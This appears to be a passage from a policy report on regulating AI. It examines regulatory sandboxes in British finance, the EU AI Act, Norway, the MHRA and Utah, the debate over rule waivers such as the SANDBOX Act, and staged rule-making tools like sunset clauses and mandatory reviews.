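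### Evidence that would change the answer

People who prefer to wait should reconsider if the harm from AI keeps growing quickly. Documented AI incidents rose about 1.55-fold in 2025, close to the rate in the illustration, but a count of incidents gives a minor error the same weight as a death. The growth would also have to last to justify regulating early. If it stopped after three periods in the illustration, the loss from waiting would never exceed 3.4, and even a very slow legislature should wait. A yearly count that used the same method each time and weighted incidents by seriousness would be more useful than another forecast.

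Rinehart's preference for detection over prevention looks sensible if governments can regularly impose binding measures within months of a warning, as Italy did with ChatGPT. If they take years, as the EU did with its high-risk rules, detection will often come too late to help, so this delay is also worth tracking.

The case for early rules would be weaker if such rules usually turned out badly. Nevada had to replace its first law on driverless cars, and Colorado its first AI law, but these cases may not be typical, because people tend to remember failures. A better test would compare how often legislatures repeal or rewrite laws passed early in a technology's life with how often they do so for laws passed later. Replacing a rule easily before it applies should count as a much smaller failure than leaving a bad one in force for decades.

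The most useful evidence for judging proposals to slow AI development would be a measurement of how much a month of safety research reduces the danger of the next model. A short delay could be worth the loss to customers if the reduction is large. If it is small, a year's delay would achieve little, and a longer one might let a rival take the lead.

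## How a regulatory sandbox works, and what finance has shown

Lawmakers who wait for evidence of harm may not get any until a product has spread widely. A regulatory sandbox is meant to provide that evidence through a small trial instead. Firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed.

The idea comes from British finance. The Government Office for Science recommended a sandbox in 2015, and the Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, whether one could work. In *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the FCA replied that a sandbox could work. Firms with new products often did not know how the rules applied to them, and the FCA thought this uncertainty delayed launches and discouraged investors.

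The FCA opened the scheme to applications in June 2016. Sixty-nine firms applied to the first round and the FCA accepted 24, including the banks HSBC and Lloyds, according to *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox* (Ellis). Other countries soon copied it, and by 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). In September 2026 the European Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes in EU countries, which *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes.

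### From application to exit

Suppose a start-up has written a robo-advice program, which recommends investments without a human adviser. To enter the FCA's sandbox today, the start-up must show that its product belongs to financial services, is genuinely new and would benefit consumers. It must also need the regulator's support and be ready to test the product, which includes having a detailed test plan, safeguards for customers and a way to compensate them, according to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*.

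FCA staff first check the application, which takes two or three weeks. A panel of senior officials then considers it, usually for another 8 to 12 weeks. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* explains that applicants who fail the first check get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. If the panel accepts the start-up, a case officer spends about four weeks helping it prepare the test.

Investment advice is a regulated activity, so the start-up also needs a licence. The FCA grants a restricted one, which covers only the agreed test and has lighter entry requirements than a full licence. The start-up then usually tests its program on a limited number of customers for about six months.

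The FCA agrees the safeguards for those customers separately for each test. In 2015 it also considered letting firms test only on people who had given informed consent, as in a clinical trial. But cautious people would refuse, so a firm would learn only how its product worked for customers who were comfortable with risk. The FCA also considered giving customers the same rights as customers of any other firm, or making firms cover every loss, including investment losses. It can still use any of these options in a particular test.

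In most of the early robo-advice tests, a qualified adviser checked the program's recommendations, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). In one test, customers received recommendations immediately but had to wait for a second message before acting on them. Another firm promised people moving house that it would sell their old home within 90 days or lend them 95% of its value without interest. The FCA made this firm hold extra capital in case it had to make many such loans.

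Every firm needs a plan for closing its test at any point with minimal harm to customers. One firm used its plan in the first year because too few customers had signed up. A start-up reports to the FCA during its test and submits a final report within three months of finishing. If the test succeeds, the start-up can ask the FCA to lift the restrictions on its licence. The FCA keeps firms' proposals confidential, but it uses what it learns to supervise other firms and make policy.

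The start-up would finish its test nine or ten months after applying, not counting any extra wait for its licence. If it had built its program on a leading AI company's newest model, that model would probably be out of date by then, so the start-up would have to test an outdated product or change the product during the test.

### Advice, waivers and supervised trials

People use "sandbox" to mean a regulator's advice, permission to depart from a rule, or a supervised trial with real customers. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, defines a sandbox as a trial without some of the usual rules. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* describes its scheme as "not regulatory exempt", which means a firm doing regulated work still needs a licence. The FCA can combine advice, waivers and a trial in one test, but each carries different risks.

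| Kind | The firm | The regulator | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Learns early which rules apply, but may rely on advice that later changes | Hears what firms are planning, but only from the firms | Gets products that fit the rules better, and faces no trial |
| Waiver of a rule | Avoids a rule that does not suit its product, but may have to comply later | Learns whether the rule is needed, but gets the blame if it was | May get a useful product sooner, but with less protection |
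| Supervised trial | Gets real customers and evidence for investors, but may spend a year on a failure | Sees the product in use, but lends its reputation to the firm | Gets a product that somebody has tested, but a few customers bear the risk |

The FCA's weakest form of advice is an "informal steer". A firm follows it at its own risk, and the FCA may change its mind. Individual guidance on how a rule applies to a test is safer, because the FCA will not act against a firm that follows it.

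The FCA can waive only its own rules. It can do so only if it is satisfied that the rule is too burdensome or would not achieve its purpose, and that a waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. It cannot waive an act of Parliament, just as American agencies could not waive the Delaney Clause on food additives. A waiver can also weaken customers' claims. If a firm with a waiver collapses, the national compensation scheme covers its customers only if the firm broke general law, for example by being negligent. The FCA can instead promise in a letter not to discipline a firm for its test. This promise does not limit what the firm owes its customers.

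In the sandbox's first year, the FCA used restricted licences more often than any other tool. The sandbox is therefore mainly a supervised trial that is easier to enter than the ordinary market, and it gives firms much less relief from the rules than its name suggests. *Is There Enough Sand in the Sandbox?* (Dardykina, 2025) describes sandboxes as soft law. That description fits the FCA's advice to firms, but its restricted licences are binding.

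### What happened to the firms

Supporters claim that sandboxes help new firms and teach regulators, but researchers have mostly studied the effects on firms. In the first two rounds of its sandbox, the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms started tests. By October 2017, three quarters of the first-round firms had completed their tests. About 90% of those were preparing a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after the test.

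These figures are encouraging but weak. Three quarters of 24 is 18, so 40% means only seven or eight firms. The FCA was also judging its own scheme and did not compare participants with similar firms outside it. The FCA's newer *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that about 71% of past participants were still active in September 2026, but some were large banks that were unlikely to close anyway. A firm can also survive after dropping the product it tested, and the FCA is still investigating this.

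Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, made a better comparison. They tracked how much money 56 start-ups from the first five rounds raised between 2014 and mid-2019. Because firms entered at different times, they could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. Entry increased the money a firm raised by about 15% over the next two years, or about $700,000 for an average deal. It also increased the chance of raising money in any quarter, which averaged 6.1%, by 3.1 percentage points. The results were almost the same when they compared 54 of the firms with 158 similar ones that never entered.

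The 15% figure is less reliable than the increase in the chance of raising money. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and the study added 1 to every amount before taking logarithms because zero has no logarithm. With so many zeros, the estimate depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. The researchers also tried two methods designed for data with many zeros and again found a positive effect.

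The gains were larger for young and small firms, and smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance. Firms also attracted more new investors, particularly from the United States. Cornelli and colleagues concluded that investors saw admission as a sign of quality and that case officers reduced firms' legal costs. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters and disappeared after about two years. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) later reported in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that entry also improved firms' survival and increased their patenting.

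### How far selection explains the gains

The FCA looks for new products, good preparation and enough resources, and so do investors, so sandbox firms might have raised more money than other firms even without the sandbox. Hellmann and colleagues tried to separate the effect of being chosen from the effect of taking part by matching each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up from the same industry and founding year that never entered. Their samples were small, with 46 pairs for company size and 38 for fundraising.

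The sandbox firms had 22 employees on average, compared with 11 for the others, and raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8%. But they did no better after entering than before. In the raw figures, the share of quarters in which they raised money fell from 19.6% to 16.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hellmann and colleagues concluded that the sandbox was better at selecting strong firms than at improving them.

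The two studies disagree less than they seem to. After adjusting for age, location and industry, Hellmann and colleagues estimated that entering the sandbox lowered the chance of raising money by about 1 percentage point. Their statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −8 to +6 points. The 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range, so the smaller study could easily have missed it.

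Cornelli and colleagues dealt with part of the selection problem by comparing early entrants with later ones, since the FCA had chosen them all. They also checked that early entrants had not been raising more money than later ones before entry. However, a start-up may apply just when it is about to launch and look for investors. Its funding would then jump soon after entry even if the sandbox had no effect.

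A lottery among suitable applicants would give a clearer answer, though the FCA might find it hard to defend rejecting good firms at random. Researchers could instead follow firms that it narrowly rejected. The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) reports that it received 142 applications and accepted 14 in the year to March 2026, so there are plenty of rejected firms. But many would make a poor comparison, because the most common reasons for refusal were a lack of need for support and a lack of genuine innovation, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*.

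Hellmann and colleagues found stronger signs of a benefit to other firms. When a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two and three quarters later, and more of its competitors raised money a year later. One possible reason is that other firms can learn what a regulator will accept from its agreement with one firm. For example, the first regulated platform that let the public buy shares in start-ups agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, so later platforms could expect to do the same.

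These effects may also have another cause. A surge of interest in mobile payments, for instance, would bring both more sandbox applications and more start-ups. The researchers tested each outcome over a range of quarters before and after entry, and only a few results were significant, some of which may be due to chance. One of the results for new start-ups was strong enough that chance is less likely to explain it.

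### What regulators have learned

The best evidence that a sandbox influenced a rule concerns stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the pound. The FCA chose four of 20 applicants, including the payments company Revolut, to test their services against its proposed rules. It published the final rules on 30 June 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Final rules for new UK crypto regime* (2026). The FCA said both the tests and the comments on its draft had informed them. The comments alone might have led to the same rules, so the FCA's statement is evidence that it used the sandbox, but not that the sandbox changed a particular rule.

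In the first year, the FCA learned a lot about obstacles that it could not remove by relaxing its own rules. Banks refused to open accounts for some start-ups, particularly those using digital currencies, and a few start-ups could not run their tests as planned. Start-ups that wanted to offer their own insurance could not meet the initial requirements for insurers. The FCA suggested that they sell policies backed by an established insurer instead, so the firms adapted to the rule. The 2017 report does not name any rule that the FCA changed because of a test.

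In 2015 the FCA suggested that the government consider widening the FCA's power to waive rules, once tests had shown which rules caused trouble. Its report on the sandbox's first year did not mention the idea. Outsiders cannot easily check what else the FCA learned, because much of the evidence is in confidential files. After each test, the FCA could publish a short note naming any rule or guidance it had changed, without revealing the firm's secrets.

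A regulator can also learn from applications without testing anything. In 2026, 37% of applications to the FCA's sandbox and its separate advice service involved AI, up from 31% in 2025. Information like this could shorten recognition delay, because officials see what firms plan to sell before many people have bought it. A sandbox does less to shorten decision delay. The stablecoin rules still went through two public consultations, so the tests added to the usual procedure without replacing any of it.

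### Objections and replies

A small trial can miss serious harm. Suppose 500 customers use the robo-adviser for six months and none of them suffers a serious loss. If each customer has a chance p of such a loss, the chance of seeing none is:

(1 − p)^500

This is about 5% when p is 0.6%. The test therefore cannot confidently rule out a risk of just under 0.6%, which would mean nearly 6,000 serious losses among a million customers. Bad pension advice may also take decades to do damage. Some harms appear only when many people use the same product, for example if a popular program prompted all its users to sell the same shares at once.

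Without the trial, the regulator would know even less, and a small trial is good at finding practical faults, such as instructions that customers misunderstand. But investors and customers may wrongly treat a successful test as proof that the product is safe. The regulator could reduce this risk by raising the limit on the number of customers in steps, although this would take longer.

Critics also worry about capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the firms it is supposed to supervise. A case officer who has helped a firm for months may want it to succeed, and the FCA later decides whether to give the firm a full licence. Most firms with a restricted licence in the first year went on to get a full one. They may have been well prepared, or the FCA may have been lenient. One protection is that a panel of senior officials, not the case officer alone, decides which firms enter. According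 to Cornelli and colleagues, Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, feared in 2018 that regulators running sandboxes could instead become gatekeepers who slow innovation.

Firms outside the sandbox may suffer because their rivals inside it get a case officer and a sign of official approval. About three quarters of the firms testing in the first round were based in London. The FCA has made access somewhat fairer by publishing its criteria and accepting applications all year, as King reported in *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*. Hellmann and colleagues' results suggest that other start-ups in the same industry gain on the whole. But they did not follow rejected applicants, so they cannot show whether those firms lost customers or investors to admitted firms.

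Sandboxes also take a lot of work for the number of firms they help. The FCA sets separate requirements for each firm, and levies on the firms it regulates help pay for this, so established companies partly fund their new competitors. Deloitte (2018) interviewed participants and reported that most start-ups had underestimated the time and resources needed to prepare a test. Neither of the two academic studies weighed this work and expense against the gains.

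Advice reaches more firms than sandbox trials do. By the end of 2023 the FCA had accepted 735 applications to its advice service and 172 to its sandbox, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*. A regulator with a small budget could therefore start with advice and save trials for questions that require real customers, such as whether people understand a warning before they invest.

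## AI sandboxes in Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. Companies can choose to bring new systems to these sandboxes before selling them. Britain's medicines regulator and the US state of Utah have run their own AI sandboxes since 2024. The British government and a US senator have also proposed larger schemes that would suspend existing rules, and most of the debate is about these proposals.

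### What the AI Act offers a company

Suppose a small company in Lyon has written software that ranks job applicants, which is one of the Act's high-risk uses. It applies to a national sandbox, and the authority has up to three months to answer. If the authority accepts the company, the two agree on a plan that lists the tests, safeguards and available help. At the end, the company receives an exit report on its activities and results, and it can ask for written proof of the tests it completed.

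The Commission adopted the detailed rules on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the preamble. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing, while an authority may charge larger ones the cost of its help. Rejected applicants can appeal, but the FCA does not allow appeals after its first check.

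Inspectors and testing bodies should take an exit report "positively into account" and speed up their own checks "to a reasonable extent". The report is not permission to sell the product, and unlike following a harmonised standard, it does not create a presumption that the product complies with the Act. The company in Lyon could spend six months in a sandbox and still have to go through the whole assessment afterwards.

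The Act protects sandbox participants from its fines if they keep to the plan and follow the authorities' guidance in good faith. Normally, a company that breaks the high-risk rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. If another regulator, such as the data protection authority, helped to supervise the test and gave guidance, the protection also covers fines under that regulator's law. It does not cover damages, so a job applicant whom the software harmed during the test could still sue. The authority can also suspend or stop a test that turns out to be dangerous.

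This protection is currently of limited use because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. A company that joined a sandbox in 2025 was protected from fines that no regulator could yet impose. Protection from privacy fines is more useful because the GDPR is already in force.

The Act also relaxes one privacy rule. Personal data collected for one purpose usually cannot be used for an unrelated one, but a sandbox participant may use lawfully collected data to train and test systems that serve a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as health, public safety, energy, transport or public services. The participant must show that anonymous or artificial data would not be enough, keep the personal data in an isolated environment, make no decisions about the people concerned and delete the data at the end. A hospital could therefore use old patient records to develop a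 tool for spotting sepsis. The company in Lyon probably could not use old job applications, because commercial hiring is not on the list.

### Why the sandboxes are late

The original deadline for opening a national sandbox was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026).

Few governments would have met the old date. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, cites an August 2025 count by Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, which found that only Spain had a sandbox running. Five states were setting theirs up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tested the procedure in a simulation, which its *AI regulatory sandboxes* lists as a pilot project. France and Denmark already ran sandboxes that took AI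 projects, but these dealt mainly with data protection.

The sandboxes were late for much the same reasons as the rules they were meant to help companies follow. A competent authority has to run the sandbox, and in June 2026 most member states had not finished naming theirs. The Commission also had to write common rules, which it published in draft in December 2025 and adopted more than three months after the original deadline for opening the sandboxes. As Marcelin points out, governments meanwhile had to design their schemes and hire and train staff without knowing what the rules would require.

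The preamble to the final rules sensibly encourages governments to start pilots before they have formally named an authority, though this advice would have been more useful in 2024.

Even the new timetable leaves companies little time for testing in a sandbox. Under the original Act, the sandboxes and the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started on the same day. Now the duties start four months after the sandboxes. If a sandbox opens on 2 August 2027 and the company in Lyon applies that day, it may wait until 2 November for an answer, which leaves one month for testing before the duties begin on 2 December. Companies that launch products in 2028 or later will benefit more.

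Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, names three challenges for governments: capacity, coordination, and making the sandboxes attractive to AI companies. The last may be the hardest, because a start-up has to prepare a plan, share its technical documents with the authority that may later inspect it, and wait. In return it gets advice, a report without legal force, and some protection from fines.

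A company can apply to a sandbox in any member state, and Marcelin warns that providers might choose the least strict one. To address this, the common rules require every authority to use the same criteria and, with narrow exceptions, the same templates, so that countries can recognise each other's results. The rules cannot ensure that small countries have as many engineers as large ones.

### Spain and Norway

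Spain announced its sandbox in 2022 and adopted a royal decree on it in November 2023. In the spring of 2025 it chose 12 high-risk systems from areas such as employment, biometrics, medical devices and essential services. In December 2025 the Spanish AI agency, AESIA, used lessons from the sandbox to publish guidelines on complying with the EU AI Act.

Those guidelines appeared about seven months before the European standards bodies adopted their first harmonised standard for the high-risk rules. They have less legal force than a standard, and the 12 companies that volunteered for supervision may not face the same problems as other companies. But they gave companies that wanted to start work in early 2026 something practical to read, and they are the best evidence in Europe that a sandbox can shorten application delay. Spain took almost three years to get from the announcement to the first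 participants and about eight more months to produce the guidelines, so most of the time went on setting up the scheme.

Norway, which is not in the EU but applies the GDPR, has a longer record with AI sandboxes. Its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, opened one in 2020 and chose four projects from 25 applications in the first round. One came from NAV, the national welfare agency. NAV wanted to predict which people on sick leave would still be off work some weeks later, so that staff could hold follow-up meetings only with those who needed them.

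After about nine months, Datatilsynet reported that NAV could probably use such predictions to support its staff's decisions. It was much less certain that the law allowed NAV to train the model on the records of people who had been off sick. Datatilsynet could not waive the GDPR, and only legislators could give NAV a clearer legal basis. The sandbox therefore shortened recognition delay, by revealing a gap in the law before NAV had put the system into use, but it could not shorten decision delay.

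### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain, including software with a medical purpose. It launched its sandbox, the AI Airlock, in the spring of 2024 and chose five technologies for the pilot that December, though taking part did not count as approval. The five included a Philips tool that summarises radiology reports and a Lenus Health tool that predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to get seriously ill.

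The second phase of the MHRA's AI sandbox lasted 13 months, from April 2025 to May 2026, according to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026). In October 2025 the MHRA named seven technologies for it, including tools for writing up consultations, diagnosing cancer and detecting eye disease. Preparation and selection took about six months, which left the companies about seven.

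Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was available from May 2025 to June 2026, about as long as this phase lasted. How much such a short lifetime matters depends on the product. A tool that writes up consultations usually relies on a large language model, often another company's, so the version a regulator examines in the autumn may have been withdrawn by the next summer. A company that detects eye disease has typically trained its own model on scans and can decide when to withdraw it.

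The Airlock's lessons go to the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Ministers and Parliament would still have to approve any change to the device regulations. On 23 November 2026 the MHRA opened another round with NICE, the body that assesses whether treatments are worth paying for. According to the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), the MHRA will develop the Commission's recommendations with makers of AI tools for mental health, clinicians and people who have had mental health problems. NICE will test new assessment methods in a separate unit, so that the experiments do not affect its live decisions.

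This round starts late in one respect, because research cited by the MHRA suggests that 37% of adults have already used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Some of those chatbots may not count as medical devices, so the MHRA may have no power over the ones people use most, and their makers don't have to apply.

### Utah's agreements

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that sets out how the state will treat a company during a trial. An agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to correct a violation before any penalty, and specify when the company must compensate users. The 2024 law limited agreements to 12 months, with one possible 12-month extension. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes companies testing products under customised oversight while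 officials study where the state may need more rules.

The office opened in July 2024 and took mental health as its first subject. Late that year it signed an agreement with ElizaChat, a start-up with a chatbot for teenagers. The company worried that regulators might treat the chatbot as an unlicensed therapist. In March 2025 the legislature passed a law on mental health chatbots. The law requires the chatbots to tell users that they are not human, and it restricts what their makers can do with users' health data and how they can advertise.

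Eight months is a short time between opening an office and passing a law. The trial probably contributed little to that speed, since the ElizaChat agreement was only a few months old. The office had also spent the eight months talking to therapists, researchers and companies, and could pass what it learned straight to legislators. Another state could consult people in the same way without waiving any rules.

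A later agreement, which Utah announced in January 2026, goes further by letting the start-up Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The agreement excludes controlled drugs, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can act alone. The American Medical Association objected that leaving doctors out puts patients at risk. Supporters reply that patients with chronic illnesses often stop taking their medicine because renewing a prescription is a nuisance.

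Even if the doctors find no dangerous error in the 250 checks, they cannot confidently rule out a rate of just under 1.2%, or nearly 12 dangerous renewals in every thousand, by the same calculation as for the robo-adviser's 500 customers. The true rate may be far lower, and human doctors make mistakes too, but the checks alone cannot show that the system is safer than a doctor. The state would learn more by continuing to check a random sample and publishing the results.

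The table compares the length of each scheme with the pace of AI releases. The fourth column shows how many times OpenAI would replace its flagship model during each scheme, at its recent average of once every 67 days.

| Scheme | What companies or agencies tested | Length | Flagship replacements | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, NAV project (2021) | Predictions of long sick leave | About 9 months | 4 | A report on a gap in the law |
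| Spain (2025) | 12 high-risk systems | About 8 months to the guidelines | 4 | Guidelines on complying with the AI Act |
| AI Airlock, second phase (2025–26) | 7 medical technologies | 13 months | 6 | Advice towards new rules, and another round |
| Utah (since 2024) | A chatbot for teenagers, prescription renewals and others | Up to 12 months, or 24 with an extension | 5 to 11 | A law on mental health chatbots |

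In each of these schemes, the model being tested would no longer be the newest by the time the trial ended. Shorter trials would help a little, but even in a three-month test, a newer flagship would usually replace the tested one before the end. A better answer is to make the test repeatable. If the MHRA kept the set of consultations on which it had judged a note-taking tool, the company could rerun them each time it changed the underlying model, and the original result would stay useful after that model was replaced. American regulators already allow something similar for medical devices. A company can describe in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, then make them without a new application.

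### The dispute over waivers

The AI Act's sandboxes help companies comply with its rules, while Utah's agreements relax some state rules. Governments disagree about how much further to relax regulation.

On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed a recommendation setting out common principles for regulatory sandboxes. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Under the recommendation, national rules should set conditions such as who can take part, who is liable, how to protect confidential information and how a product reaches the market afterwards. They should also include a procedure for stopping an experiment that fails or could do harm. Governments should cooperate across borders, collect and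 analyse results, and keep the paperwork light.

The recommendation creates a framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to the Commission's announcement in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser* (2026). The AI Act's sandboxes, which have their own detailed rules, therefore seem to fall outside it. The recommendation is also not binding, which helps to explain why it moved quickly. The Commission proposed it on 9 September and the governments agreed to it in less than three months, while the compulsory AI sandboxes will have taken more than six years from the Commission's proposal to their new deadline. Divissenko reads the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, since a country that tries an exemption without problems can argue for dropping the rule.

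The British government wants to use sandboxes in this way. In October 2025 it proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which companies could test AI products across the economy while the state temporarily changed or suspended particular rules. It suggested starting with areas such as healthcare, professional services, transport and robotics in manufacturing. Companies would need a licence, and officials could stop a test or fine a company that broke its terms. The government said that some protections would always apply, including those for consumers, workers, safety, fundamental rights and intellectual property.

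Ministers argued that many rules assume a person will do the work. For example, a requirement that a person sign each document may add cost without adding safety once software prepares them more accurately. Ministers also asked whether the government should have a quicker way to make a change permanent after a successful trial, with Parliament's approval.

This power is the most important part of the proposal for anyone worried about regulatory lag. Evidence from the FCA's sandbox still had to go through the usual consultations. A Growth Lab with this power could also shorten the delay in making decisions, by removing some of the scrutiny from lawmaking. That scrutiny exists because a rule can have a purpose that a six-month trial does not reveal.

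The consultation closed on 2 January 2026. Suspending an act of Parliament requires another act. The King's Speech in May 2026 included no AI bill, so the powers would have to come through a bill on another subject.

The American proposal goes furthest. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. A company that uses or develops AI could request a two-year waiver of a federal regulation that hindered its work, renewable for up to ten years in total. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would pass the request to the agency responsible, which would have a limited time to review it. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the office's director. The company would have to explain how it would manage risks to health, safety and consumers, and people it harmed could still sue.

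Cruz argued that American companies need room to test products that old rules were not written for, and that the United States would otherwise lose ground to China. Business groups supported the bill. The appeal to the White House addresses a real problem, because officials have good reason to refuse waivers when they would get the blame if somebody were hurt.

Opponents think the bill is only nominally about AI. In September 2026, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described it as "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". Companies in nearly every industry now use AI. A meat processor that used it to inspect carcasses could ask for relief from an inspection rule, and a lender that used it to assess borrowers could ask for relief from a disclosure rule. Whether the charge is fair depends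 on how strong a link officials would require between the AI and the rule, and the bill would give the White House the final say on that.

The waivers also seem too long for an experiment. The FCA's trials usually last about six months. A ten-year waiver would span about 54 of OpenAI's flagship models and at least two presidential elections. For that decade, a company with a waiver would compete against rivals that had to follow rules it did not.

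The SANDBOX Act will expire if the Senate and the House do not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Cruz could reintroduce it, but Democrats will then control both chambers and he will no longer chair the committee.

Both sides in this dispute need to say what a successful trial would prove. Companies in a sandbox are volunteers that officials chose because they were well prepared, and they know they are being watched. If ten such companies work without a safety rule for two years and nobody is hurt, the rule may be unnecessary, or it may be unnecessary only for careful companies under supervision. A government that repealed it for everybody would be relying on evidence about the companies that least needed it. Removing the rule in steps, with more companies and less supervision each time, would be slower but would test whether companies in general need it.

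Waivers also help with only one kind of lag, when a rule is no longer needed but still applies, such as an outdated requirement for a human signature. They do little about dangerous abilities in new models, because most countries have hardly any rules on these to waive.

### Models that millions of people already use

A sandbox depends on the regulator seeing a product while few people use it. That is rarely possible with general-purpose models. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a limited group for 13 days before releasing it to the public, which was too little time for any regulator to set up, run and evaluate a trial.

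The AI Act's sandboxes are for AI systems before they go on the market, so a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would not normally qualify. There are two partial exceptions. The Commission's draft rules also admitted systems that a company was substantially modifying, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* (2025). Under the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office may, but does not have to, run its own sandbox for systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. OpenAI could take a new product built on its own model there, while a start-up using the same model would go to a national sandbox.

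A defined use is much easier to test than a general-purpose model. The clear question in Doctronic's trial is whether the system renews the right prescriptions. Nobody could write a comparable plan for a model that people use for homework, legal advice, computer code and companionship, because there is no list of uses to test and no single measure of success. Sandboxes therefore suit the products that companies build on general-purpose models better than the models themselves, and many of the harms that lawmakers worry about arise in those products.

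Sandboxes are poorly suited to assessing the risk of deliberate misuse, because the people in a trial have agreed to take part and do not intend harm. A year of trouble-free use by 500 volunteers gives almost no evidence of what one skilled criminal could do with the same model. Specialists who try to make it behave harmfully will find out more in a week.

For ordinary harms, however, a large number of users could be an advantage. The FCA's small trials could not rule out rare injuries. If a company gave a new safety feature for teenagers to 100,000 randomly chosen users and shared the results with a regulator, they could detect effects that a trial of 500 people would miss. Companies routinely run such experiments on their own products, usually without telling users, but a regulator would find that harder to justify. When companies test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox,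 the AI Act generally requires participants' informed consent, and people who agree may differ from those who do not. The FCA faced the same difficulty in 2015, when it considered testing only on customers who had consented.

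## Staged rule-making

Lawmakers who cannot test a general-purpose model in a sandbox have to regulate something that is already on sale and still changing, so they may want a rule that is easy to revise. Staged rule-making introduces rules in steps, with dates, reviews, expiry or triggers set in advance. In the earlier timing example, starting a law early had a much smaller downside if lawmakers could drop it before it applied. Staged rules offer a similar advantage after a law is in force.

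| Tool | How it works | Delay it mainly shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Phased start dates | Simple duties apply first and harder ones later | Application, for the simple duties |
| Sunset clause | A law ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it | Decision, because doubters accept a temporary law sooner |
| Mandatory review | Somebody must reassess the rule by a set date | Recognition of faults in the rule |
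| Delegated act | The European Commission updates part of an EU law | Decision |
| Fast procedure for minor changes | An agency skips some of the usual steps | Decision |
| Numerical trigger | A duty covers any product above a set number | Decision, for each new product |
| If-then rule | A duty binds only once a stated capability appears | Decision, and application if firms prepare early |

### Dates set in advance

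The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The year without enforcement gave companies time to adapt, but it also let them ignore the duties without an immediate penalty. Staged rules fail when a start date depends on work that someone else has not finished, as happened with the AI Act's high-risk duties.

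Sunset clauses can help a law pass quickly. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with 16 of its surveillance powers due to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two unchanged in 2010. In 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used one of these powers to collect millions of Americans' phone records. Many members of Congress had not known this when they voted. Congress banned the bulk collection in 2015, when the power was again about to expire. The deadline helped that time because members by then knew what they were renewing. A sunset clause can also end a power by accident. The surviving provisions lapsed in 2020 after the two chambers failed to agree on terms.

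A rule stays in force during a mandatory review. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. The Commission can add a high-risk use itself, but a new ban, such as the one on nudifier apps, needs a new law.

Reviews fail when officials can miss deadlines without consequence. In 1984, Congress addressed this problem by giving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fixed dates for setting treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed a date, a ban on burying the waste would take effect automatically. This gave industry a reason to want the standards on time, and the EPA, which often missed deadlines, met the main ones set by this law.

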